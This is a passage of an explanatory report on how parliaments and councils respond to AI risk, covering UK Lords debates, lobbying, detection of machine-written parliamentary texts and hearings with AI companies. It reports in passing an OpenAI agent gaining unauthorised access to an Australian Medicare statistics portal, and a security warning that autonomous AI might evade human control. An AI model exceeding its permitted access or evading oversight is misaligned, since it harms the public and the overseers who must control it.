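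The campaign had also found people who needed little persuading. Fairfax said he had first spoken about the subject in his 20s, after reading the book *The Silicon Idol*. Clement-Jones had co-chaired Parliament's cross-party group on AI for nine years. For such members, a campaign mainly supplies material, a timetable and colleagues to act with. Other members may have been new to the subject, and a briefing could matter far more to them.

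The total of 125 shows little about what the supporters want. Ahmed describes a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence formally as a threat to national and global security. Clement-Jones listed much tougher proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a requirement for companies to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system, and licences for advanced AI. Berger told Ahmed that success would also mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI. A member could easily support formal recognition but oppose the ban. The two Houses have well over 1,300 members, so the supporters are a small minority, though not a negligible one for a subject this new.

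### The Lords debates of January 2026

Both January debates were "questions for short debate", in which a peer puts a question to the government, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies. There is no vote, so nobody needs a majority and the government can't lose.

Fairfax based his question on a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control. He asked the government to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. On 29 January, according to Hansard, Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium. He argued that countries had agreed on chemical weapons and, during the Cold War, on nuclear arms.

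Hunt also borrowed an argument that Baroness Harding, a Conservative, had made on 8 January. In the 1980s, a committee under Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when laboratories could keep them alive for only about two days. Britain had set the limit before scientists could reach it. Harding wanted a similar inquiry for AI, with philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers. The example supports acting early, but it is weaker support for a moratorium, because a government can inspect the embryo laboratories in its own country, whereas most frontier AI companies are in the United States or China.

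Few of those who doubted a moratorium thought the danger was imaginary. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would stand in the way. She wanted British companies to report how they use AI and submit to audits. Lord Tarassenko, an independent crossbench peer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested that the government consult on making the AI Security Institute a statutory body and on requiring companies to let it test their models, which they now do voluntarily. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, said that moratoriums don't work and that disease research needs the technology.

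Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, said that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that a one-sided moratorium would leave its development to North Korea or al-Qaeda. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so the second objection did not address his proposal, although a treaty that some countries refused to sign would be one-sided in practice. The claim about hiding is doubtful while frontier AI depends on huge data centres. Lord Goldsmith had pointed out on 8 January that the most advanced systems need chips made with scarce machines, which gives governments something to monitor. Markham's claim would be stronger if somebody found a way to build such systems with much less computing hardware.

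Baroness Bennett, a Green, was more sceptical about the technology. She said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI, and that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) might never reach it. She was more worried about public services that depend on AI and stop working when they lose power or data.

Neither minister accepted the movers' requests. On 8 January Lord Leong told peers that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, for example in medicine or finance. He said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and the government was investing up to £15 million in research on keeping advanced AI controllable. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this approach gave a "free pass" to the developers of general-purpose AI. Leong answered that AI has several layers and the government was still working out which to regulate. On 29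 January Baroness Lloyd repeated the main points, declined to speculate about legislation, and finished with the government's plans for growth. She did not say whether the government was for or against a moratorium.

The debates put the government's position on record, and that position later shifted. Berger noted in July that a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, and by late 2026 Andy Burnham was asking other countries to agree to safeguards. There is too little evidence to give the Lords much of the credit, because the change of prime minister and the attack on Hugging Face both came in between.

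Speakers in both debates hardly mentioned the public, and none cited an opinion poll of ordinary people. The movers relied on MI5, Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, and they often used the same quotations. Baroness Cass said on 8 January that she could discard some of hers because peers had already heard them. Shared briefings would explain the repetition, but so would the quotations' fame. Errors can spread in the same way. Clement-Jones said that every country signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, within two years. But it took until 2009 for every member of the United Nations to ratify it, and neither of the two speakers who followed him corrected him.

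### What 33 parliaments talk about

In 33 national parliaments, the share of speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, measured this by searching 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026 with lists of words in many languages.

This is a real increase from a low base, but the word lists were deliberately broad. A speech about subsidies for factory robots counts as much as one about human extinction, and the researchers expected to catch some speeches that weren't about AI. The 2026 figure covers only January to April. The researchers chose parliaments whose records they could get speech by speech, so the 33 aren't a representative sample. Where a parliament has two houses, they counted only the lower one, so the data exclude the January debates in the Lords.

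The study mainly examined how politicians connect AI with work. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to pick out 5,317 speeches on this subject from the 19,411 that matched the word lists. In a check of 538 speeches, the model's choices matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so members are talking more about the worry that ranks first in most opinion polls.

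The policies they propose are further from public opinion. Of the policy responses in these speeches, 55.2% were about encouraging AI and investing in it, and 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it. Training made up 20.6%, and compensation for people who lose out made up just 2.3%. The proposed regulation was often about something narrower than jobs, and its largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. Radical-left parties were the clearest supporters of restriction. Governing parties tended to be more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties.

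Chueri and Törnberg think public unease may be outpacing the positions parties have taken, but they do not claim to have proved it. The voter surveys and the speeches come from different countries and years. A member who talks about investment in the chamber may also vote for regulation later. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that campaigners have filled parliaments with alarm.

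### Lobbying and election money

Companies have their own ways to reach legislators and the money to use all of them. In the 2026 US midterms, much of the industry's support went through super PACs, campaign organisations that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

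This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that election spending can't simply overcome public anger about AI. Democrats won by a wide margin in an election about many issues besides AI, and some industry-backed candidates would probably have lost however much their supporters spent. Spending can also influence legislators without winning a race. A legislator who expects a well-funded opponent next time may quietly drop a bill, and exit polls wouldn't show that.

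Companies can also bypass a parliament by lobbying the executive. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress then had to respond to a decision already made. The issue still reached Congress. After the midterms, with members of both parties pushing for tighter export controls and Huang due to testify before House and Senate panels, Nvidia sought out lobbyists with ties to the Democrats.

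Companies can also influence government in less visible ways. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, told the Lords on 8 January that British AI companies keep complaining to her that American ones dominate discussions about the government's fund for home-grown AI. On 29 January Hunt congratulated the government on a scheme to bring AI experts into the civil service, which Meta was backing with $1 million. The scheme may be useful, but it also gives Meta goodwill and contacts in Whitehall that a worried voter doesn't have.

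### Machine-written text

Parliaments have long used the volume and quality of what people write to them as a rough sign of how much the public cares. AI now lets people write a lot, and write well, with little effort. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for machine-written text in the British and Swedish parliaments. They studied documents parliaments publish, not letters they receive, so their results bear only indirectly on public concern.

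To get examples of both human and machine writing, the researchers took 1,400 texts in each language from before the public had chatbots, had a language model summarise each one, and then had a model write a full text from the summary. They used these pairs to train a program that gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words. A word's starting weight is (*m* − *h*) / (*m* + *h*), where *m* is how often it occurs in the machine-written texts and *h* is how often it occurs in the human ones. A word found only in machine-written texts starts at +1, and one found only in human texts starts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights in it, plus a constant, and labels the text machine-written if the total is zero or more.

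One clue was that the models tended to write "United Kingdom" where people wrote "UK", but no single word decides the result. The program correctly classified 95.0% of previously unseen paragraphs in English and 97.2% in Swedish.

| Share of texts labelled machine-written | Start of period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, whole text | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (to 29 April 2026) |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (to 29 April 2026) |
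| Sweden, whole text | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

Almost nobody in parliament could have used a chatbot in the early period, so the early figures show how often the program wrongly flags human writing. For British paragraphs, it did so in 2.4% of texts, which is far too low to explain the figure of 15.5%. Suvanto and colleagues warn against comparing the two countries directly, since the program may work better in one language. A writer can also evade detection. When the researchers asked a model to make one machine-written example sound more human, some of the new versions narrowly passed as human. The researchers also searched for texts that disclosed the use of AI and found none.

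The two countries' texts are also different kinds of document. The Swedish ones are motions, in which members of parliament make proposals. Suvanto and colleagues call the British ones motions too, but they are Hansard written statements, which ministers use to make announcements. The British result therefore mostly reflects how the government writes, and it would be unfair to hold it against backbench MPs.

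An MP's staff can't tell by eye which letters and petitions were written by a machine. Earlier experiments reviewed by Suvanto and colleagues found that people identify machine-written text at about the level of chance. Staff also shouldn't throw out everything a machine helped to write, because someone with poor English may use a chatbot to explain a real problem clearly. To find out whether a concern is genuine, staff would do better to check that the sender exists and lives in the constituency, and then phone them.

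### Transmission or manufacture?

One argument that ControlAI transmits public concern is based on timing. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that concern about AI was already widespread in Britain in late 2024, and a campaign aimed at legislators is very unlikely to have produced it. Worried people are also hard to organise. AI companies with billions at stake will hire lobbyists, while people who are uneasy about superintelligence have jobs and families and will rarely write to a peer, so without campaign groups legislators would hear mostly from the companies.

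The case that concern in the Lords was manufactured is that it differed somewhat from the public's. Jobs lead most polls, but the speakers mentioned employment only in passing and spoke mostly about control and extinction. The campaign also supplied factual claims as well as enthusiasm. Ritchie told the House that no technical solution to controlling superintelligence was in sight, and she named ControlAI's advisers as her source. The claim may well be right, and she quoted OpenAI as saying that more technical work was necessary, but an organisation that wants a ban has an obvious interest in members believing it.

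Both are partly true. The public was worried about AI before ControlAI reached Parliament, and large majorities in several polls would accept slower development. But ControlAI chose which worry to press and what the government should do about it. Public support for its remedy is less certain, since the finding that just under two-thirds of Americans want a pause comes from a poll for another organisation that campaigns for one. Other groups also choose which public concerns to emphasise. Climate Power presented a vote about many things as one about data centres, and companies tell ministers the public wants growth.

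Members can reduce the distortion by saying who helped them. Fairfax, Hunt, Foster and Ritchie named ControlAI in the chamber or committee room, and Clement-Jones declared that he advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation. Anyone who reads those speeches can take those connections into account. But when a legislator drops a bill after a call from a lobbyist, the record doesn't mention the call.

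## What do hearings with AI companies achieve?

At a hearing, a committee of legislators questions witnesses, usually in public and on camera. AI companies tell legislators a good deal in private, and a hearing is one of the few occasions when voters can hear both the questions and the answers.

Committees hold hearings partly to get facts on the record, so that nobody can later claim not to have known them. A witness may also make a promise that members can quote back at the company, though breaking it usually harms only the company's reputation. Publicity gives companies and ministers a reason to work out a position before anyone asks for it. The committee can then base a report or a bill on the evidence. A hearing can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others, so judging it only by whether a law followed would be a mistake.

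### The Commons session of 13 October 2026

In the most useful recent example, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 22 September 2026 to give evidence on AI security. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists some of its questions. It asks whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. It also asks whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including signs that human control might be failing. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee also requested written answers before the session.

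The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the session's three panels, each about an hour long. The first panel included Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI, the AI researcher Aengus Lynch, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute (AISI). The four companies appeared on the second panel, and AISI's director and two senior civil servants on the third.

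Kokotajlo told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that OpenAI had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous", but he had left in late 2024 and acknowledged that the culture might have changed since. Both men are good witnesses to what happened to them at OpenAI, but weaker ones to how much risk every company was taking in the autumn of 2026, because by then they were judging from outside.

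MPs put this evidence to the companies straight away, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies gave different answers on whether the law should bind them. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments weren't enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI was more cautious. He wanted some elements to be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and thought voluntary commitments were a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models.

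When an MP asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, he did not answer yes or no, but said his company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta said Britain was not starting from scratch because it already had regulators for particular sectors. Sherman had taken a similar position in February, before the July attack on Hugging Face. He told Parliament's human rights committee that the British strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach" and praised AISI, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. It is useful for legislators to know that the attack apparently did not change Meta's public position on British rules.

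The four companies have different commercial interests, so the split between two that seem responsible and two that seem evasive may not reflect responsibility alone. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety. He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper rivals with open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Mozilla estimated in September that the best of these were a little over four months behind the leading closed American models. Rules that are hard for open-weight developers to meet could protect OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Meta has released open-weight models itself. This doesn't make Booth-Smith wrong, but MPs would do better to ask whether a given rule would reduce the danger than to guess why a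 company supports it.

### Promises with conditions

OpenAI and Anthropic also told the committee what they would do if Britain's intelligence agencies or AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would investigate at once and could halt the model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both men also said a developer can't always switch off models that other companies host on their own computers.

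These commitments are more specific than most of what companies say about safety. But Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing, and OpenAI promised only to investigate. It described what else it could do but didn't promise to do it. An MP who wanted a firmer commitment could have asked each company what evidence would be enough and how long it would take to withdraw a model that somebody else hosts.

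The New York City Council had run into the same difficulty eight days earlier. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company hadn't chosen. According to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026), Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that the company wouldn't release models it did not consider safe. This relied on the company's own judgement instead of a test that outsiders could check, as Menin had asked. Dwyer did concede that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough, so OpenAI had already taken that position publicly when Duff Gordon said something similar in London.

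Duff Gordon could cite OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes him as saying the model "didn't refuse enough". Cancelling a flagship product is presumably expensive, which makes it more believable evidence of caution than a promise or a statement of values. Still, OpenAI designed the test, judged the result and decided how to respond. No British body could have stopped the company from releasing the model anyway.

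Officials confirmed that point in the last hour of the hearing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said that his institute can't stop a company from releasing a model, even if AISI thinks it is dangerous. He said that AISI doesn't certify, approve or reject models. When an MP asked whether the whole regime was voluntary, Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, said that it was for the moment. Less than three weeks earlier, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, had reported that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. By that account, Anthropic was using its freedom to withhold models from testing, even though it spoke more strongly for mandatory rules than the other companies did.

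### What the order of the panels did

MPs heard the former staff first, so they could question the companies about specific allegations while these were fresh, and the companies couldn't say they needed time to study them. Two companies then described how they would respond to a warning from AISI, and an hour later MPs could ask AISI what power it had if a company ignored one.

In February 2023, an earlier committee had used the opposite order, hearing Google, BT and Microsoft before two professors of computer science, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The professors could comment on what the companies had said, but MPs could not put the professors' points to the companies in that session.

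The October order also meant that the companies' hour ended before de Zoete explained how little AISI can do, so MPs could not use his answer to press Larter or Sherman on whether AISI should have more power. Kokotajlo and Adler had no chance to reply to the companies either. A short final panel with all the witnesses would have solved both problems, though it would have made the afternoon longer.

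Some of what the officials admitted was already known. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which another Commons committee found that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, couldn't get some developers' models for testing before release. That committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused. So MPs had known for more than two years that access depended on goodwill. The October session added a plain confirmation from a senior official and a public disagreement among the companies.

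Letters would probably not have produced either. After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking, among other things, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne a week later, enclosing an article he had written for *The Times* and saying the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A minister can send a reply like that and hear no more about it for weeks, whereas the MP questioning Little in person could have asked her again immediately.

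### From evidence to recommendations

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, five weeks after the session. It identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, several of which closely match what witnesses had said. De Zoete's evidence matches two of them, the lack of a legal right to examine models and the lack of a power to stop their deployment. OpenAI had accepted the case for mandatory incident reporting, whose absence is a third. The former employees' account of pressure at work supports a fourth, weak protection for whistleblowers.

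The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It also wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. Those powers go far beyond the incident reporting that Duff Gordon had suggested starting with. Seven of the committee's 11 members belonged to the governing Labour Party, which makes it harder for ministers to dismiss the criticism as opposition politics.

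Five weeks is quick for a committee report. That left little time to test the evidence about how companies behave, much of which came from former employees or company representatives. The inquiry will stay open, so the committee can still test these claims in more detail.

### When there is an incident to ask about

Much of the London session was about what the rules should be, so witnesses could answer with opinions. Legislators have a better chance of establishing facts when something has gone wrong in their own country. On 23 September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). OpenAI then had to answer for the incident at an Australian parliamentary inquiry.

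The agent accessed a portal for statistics rather than a store of patients' records, so what it saw may matter less than the roughly three months between the access and the announcement. A committee can ask when OpenAI found out, whom it told and how soon, and whether the government noticed for itself. It can then compare the company's dates with the government's. Asking for dates also makes it harder for a witness to talk about standards instead.

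The Australian case also shows that committees depend on others to discover incidents. Members can't ask about an intrusion they have never heard of, and the public learned of this one from the prime minister. Mandatory incident reporting, the measure OpenAI was most willing to accept in London, would give committees more such factual questions to ask.

### Open and closed sessions in Washington

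The US Senate tried both public and private questioning in 2023. On 16 May, a subcommittee of its Judiciary Committee heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by a computer clone of his voice. The recording was theatre, but it also showed everyone in the room what voice cloning could do.

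Altman told the senators that the technology could go "quite wrong" and proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Marcus also wanted a new agency, while Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI. In September, Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley published a framework for a law based on licensing, but Congress did not enact it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful AI. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, since the political climate and the competition with China were different by then. But he made both statements in public, so anyone can compare them, and the difference is a reason to be careful with what Booth-Smith and Duff Gordon told MPs in 2026.

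The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, instead held nine AI Insight Forums, closed to the public and the press, between September and December 2023. More than 150 people took part, including company heads, union leaders, civil rights advocates and academics. Schumer thought that people would speak more frankly in private and that senators needed to learn before they legislated. After the first forum, whose guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, he told reporters that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI.

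Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, objected to letting technology billionaires address senators behind closed doors, where most senators could only listen. Hawley also complained about the format. Their objection seems right for company heads, who can speak to senators privately whenever they like, but less convincing for mid-level engineers or civil servants, who might well say more without cameras. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that recommended the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence, and left most of the rules to the Senate's committees. Neither the closed meetings nor the public hearing led to a licensing law, though the hearing left voters a record of who had asked for one.

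### The power to summon and its limits

LBC reported that MPs had "summoned" the four companies to the October session, but the committee had only invited them. It could have summoned them, because the House of Commons gives its select committees the right to send for "persons, papers and records". If somebody declines an invitation, a committee can issue a formal order. If the person still refuses, the committee can report the refusal to the House, which can find the person in contempt.

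The House of Commons has only weak powers against witnesses who refuse to appear. It last fined anyone in 1666 and hasn't imprisoned a non-member since the 19th century. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee in 2018. The House found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019, and by the end of July he was the prime minister's chief adviser. In the United States, defying a congressional subpoena is a crime, although federal prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. A subpoena is therefore a more serious threat there, at least when the administration also wants it enforced.

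Foreign companies present a further problem, because a committee can't enforce an order against somebody who stays abroad. The best-known example is from 2018, when a Commons committee under Damian Collins was investigating disinformation and Facebook's handling of personal data. The committee asked Zuckerberg several times to give evidence, and he declined each time, though he testified to the US Congress that April. Collins then worked with other parliaments, and on 27 November members from nine countries met at Westminster as an International Grand Committee, hoping that Zuckerberg would find it harder to refuse them all at once. He still refused, so they questioned Richard Allan, a Facebook policy executive, who sat next to an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name in front of it.

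The empty chair made the news around the world, but the committee didn't get its witness. It had more success with documents. The founder of Six4Three, a small American company that was suing Facebook, was in London that month with internal Facebook papers from the case. Collins used the summoning power to make him hand them over, although a Californian court had sealed them, and the committee published about 250 pages in December. The power applies to anyone physically in the country, so the founder's presence in London mattered more than where the company was based.

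A British committee can therefore usually summon an AI company's local policy staff but not the people who decide whether to train or release a model. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London. All four company witnesses in October worked on policy or public affairs. Anthropic's Booth-Smith sits in the House of Lords, as Allan did in 2018, and a Commons committee cannot summon a peer. If Anthropic had declined the invitation, the committee could have summoned its other staff in Britain but not him.

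New York's council had more leverage because the companies operate in its country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify on 5 October only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Menin's account in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Meta had agreed without a threat. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed away despite a subpoena. The threat worked on companies that cared how a refusal would look, but a company that doesn't care can probably ignore a subpoena, since the hearing will be over before the matter reaches a court.

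### Who gets to testify

Committees choose their witnesses, which greatly affects what they hear. Most systematic research on this is about hearings in general, not those on AI. The largest study, *How Are Politicians Informed?* by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, covers 74,082 hearings in the US Congress between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witness appearances. It found that different kinds of witness provide different amounts of analytical information, and that partisan considerations affect how much a committee turns to outsiders and which ones it invites. In Britain, Marc Geddes studied Commons committees in the 2013–14 session and found that most witnesses were men and a disproportionate number came from London.

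The AI sessions in the Commons fit the general finding that a committee's choice of witnesses shapes the evidence it hears. In April 2026, the Business and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI and the workforce by hearing from two academics, Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall. In the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Hall says of AI companies that "they cry wolf all the time". Anthropic had just described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release, and she thought a large part of this was marketing. Lawrence told MPs to listen less to the big technology companies and more to citizens and small businesses. Hall also thought there was still time to develop ways to measure whether a model is safe.

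Six months later, the same committee heard from former insiders who thought the danger was urgent, and nobody on the first panel shared Hall's doubts about the companies' warnings. The attack on Hugging Face between the two hearings is a good reason for the change, and it weakens the idea that the warnings were mostly marketing. Booth-Smith told MPs in October that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, but he was describing his own company's product, and somebody like Hall might have asked how many were serious.

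The committee's report draws on both sessions. It uses Hall's evidence to support the passage on Britain's chance to export AI assurance, the business of testing and checking AI systems. It bases its claim that frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks on a few early answers in the new inquiry, most of which probably came from the first panel on 13 October. Hearing from a sceptic might not have changed the MPs' conclusion, but it would have strengthened the published case for it.

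Everyone on the October witness list had worked in AI. The list included no translator who had lost her work and nobody who had been wrongly refused a benefit, although jobs are the top concern in most opinion polls about AI. The session was about security and the April inquiry had covered work, so leaving them out was reasonable as long as the committee hears from such people somewhere.

Current employees are harder to get as witnesses than former ones. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Parliament invited him to give evidence, according to *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026). He was not on the October list, but he did testify in New York. The committee heard that contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers and Law. In November,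 after Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release, the Texas congressman Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). Evidence from current staff is what committees most lack, since former staff can describe only the models that existed when they left.

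### Are hearings theatre?

Byrne was open about wanting a public effect. According to Infobae, he told Wired that the October session was meant to expose the differences between the companies and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. He had reached that conclusion before the witnesses testified, so he wasn't conducting a neutral investigation. But he did not invent the disagreement between Anthropic and Meta, or Little's answer, and both would have been just as informative if he had been undecided.

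Theatre does more harm when it makes members miss an answer. In New York, Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe and concluded that none could. Alice Friend of Google had told her that the science isn't yet rigorous enough for precise probabilities, an important admission from a company that builds these systems. But Logan Graham of Anthropic had said that his company publishes estimates of how likely certain threats are. Menin would have done better to ask him for the numbers, and then ask Friend what was wrong with them.

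Park, one of the researchers who counted witnesses, has also studied grandstanding, which means using a hearing to send a political message rather than to seek information. *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021) draws on transcripts of 12,820 hearings in the US House of Representatives. People rated how much grandstanding a sample of members' statements contained, and a computer model trained on those ratings scored the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had less power over policy, for example when they were in the minority and the other party also held the presidency. On this evidence, AI hearings should attract a lot of grandstanding, because a city council or a British select committee has very little direct power over a company in California.

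Committees could still influence government even if their members grandstand. The main British study is *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London. It followed seven Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010 and coded nearly 2,000 of their recommendations by how big a change the committee wanted, whether the government accepted it in its reply, and whether the government later carried it out. The government accepted about 40% at least in part and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often than those for big ones, but around a third of the recommendations for significant changes succeeded.

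That is a higher success rate than the word "theatre" suggests, though some of the credit may be undeserved, because a recommendation counts as a success even if ministers were already planning to do what it says. Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that he wanted independent experts to check AI developers, but he could have got the idea from many people besides Byrne. Benton and Russell knew about this problem and also interviewed ministers, officials and committee members. They concluded that numbers alone can mislead and leave out some of the most important influence. Officials told them that before making a decision, they considered how it would sound in front of a committee. If AI companies do the same, a hearing could affect decisions in the weeks before it takes place, and counting recommendations would not detect that effect.

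The study is less useful for understanding AI companies than governments, because a company in San Francisco doesn't answer to Parliament as ministers do. Altman's change of position on licensing is only one case, but it suggests that what a company says at a hearing is a poor guide to what it will support two years later. Hearings with AI companies probably achieve most when they give a committee material it can use to press its own government.

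By that standard, the October session can't be judged yet. By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its response is due by about 18 January 2027. If it acted on the committee's ten gaps at the same rate as on the significant changes in Benton and Russell's sample, it would address about three. Which three would matter a great deal, because ministers would accept a duty to report incidents far more readily than a regulator with the power to halt training.

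## Does a parliament need a committee for AI?

AI falls within the remit of almost every committee a parliament has. In Britain, the committees on business, science and human rights have all worked on it in 2026, and committee chairs have questioned the prime minister about it. Spreading the work means each question goes to members who know the field, so a health committee can judge what a diagnostic system would do to a hospital. But every committee has to learn the basics of AI for itself, and the risk of losing control of AI can easily be missed because it isn't any one department's job.

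A parliament can leave AI to the committee that already covers technology or create a committee for AI alone. South Africa relies on its communications committee, while Ireland has created an AI committee. Members of the US Congress argued in the autumn of 2026 about whether to create one too.

### Ireland's committee

The Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence has members from both houses of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas. Its chair, Malcolm Byrne, and its deputy chair, James Geoghegan, come from the two main governing parties. Most Irish committees shadow a single government department, but according to the IPU, this one oversees the use of AI in every department. It also has the unusual job of helping members and the public understand AI better.

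The committee seems to date from the spring of 2025, when the new Oireachtas set up its committees. The IPU dates it to November 2024, which is almost certainly wrong, because the Dáil, the lower house, dissolved on 8 November for a general election and the new one didn't meet until 18 December. The committee's initial mandate is two and a half years, so it should run until about the end of 2027.

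The committee works in modules, which have covered AI in democracy, education, justice and public services, as well as images, deepfakes and consent. It has also consulted youth, disability and justice organisations. Most of these topics concern uses of AI that people already encounter. No module covers frontier AI or loss of control, although some of the leading AI companies have large offices in Ireland and the committee could question their staff. So a committee devoted to AI can focus on present-day harms as much as any other committee.

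Ireland's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its first interim report on 16 December 2025, with 85 recommendations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. The committee asked for stronger regulators, an observatory to track gaps in AI skills and disruption to jobs, and measures on privacy and copyright. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* adds that it wanted a National AI Office by August 2026 and a citizens' assembly. A second interim report followed in June 2026, and the committee will publish a final report when it finishes its work.

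The committee made 85 recommendations before it was a year old. With that many, a government can pick the easy ones. The National AI Office is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because the government had already announced in September 2025 that it would open the office by August 2026.

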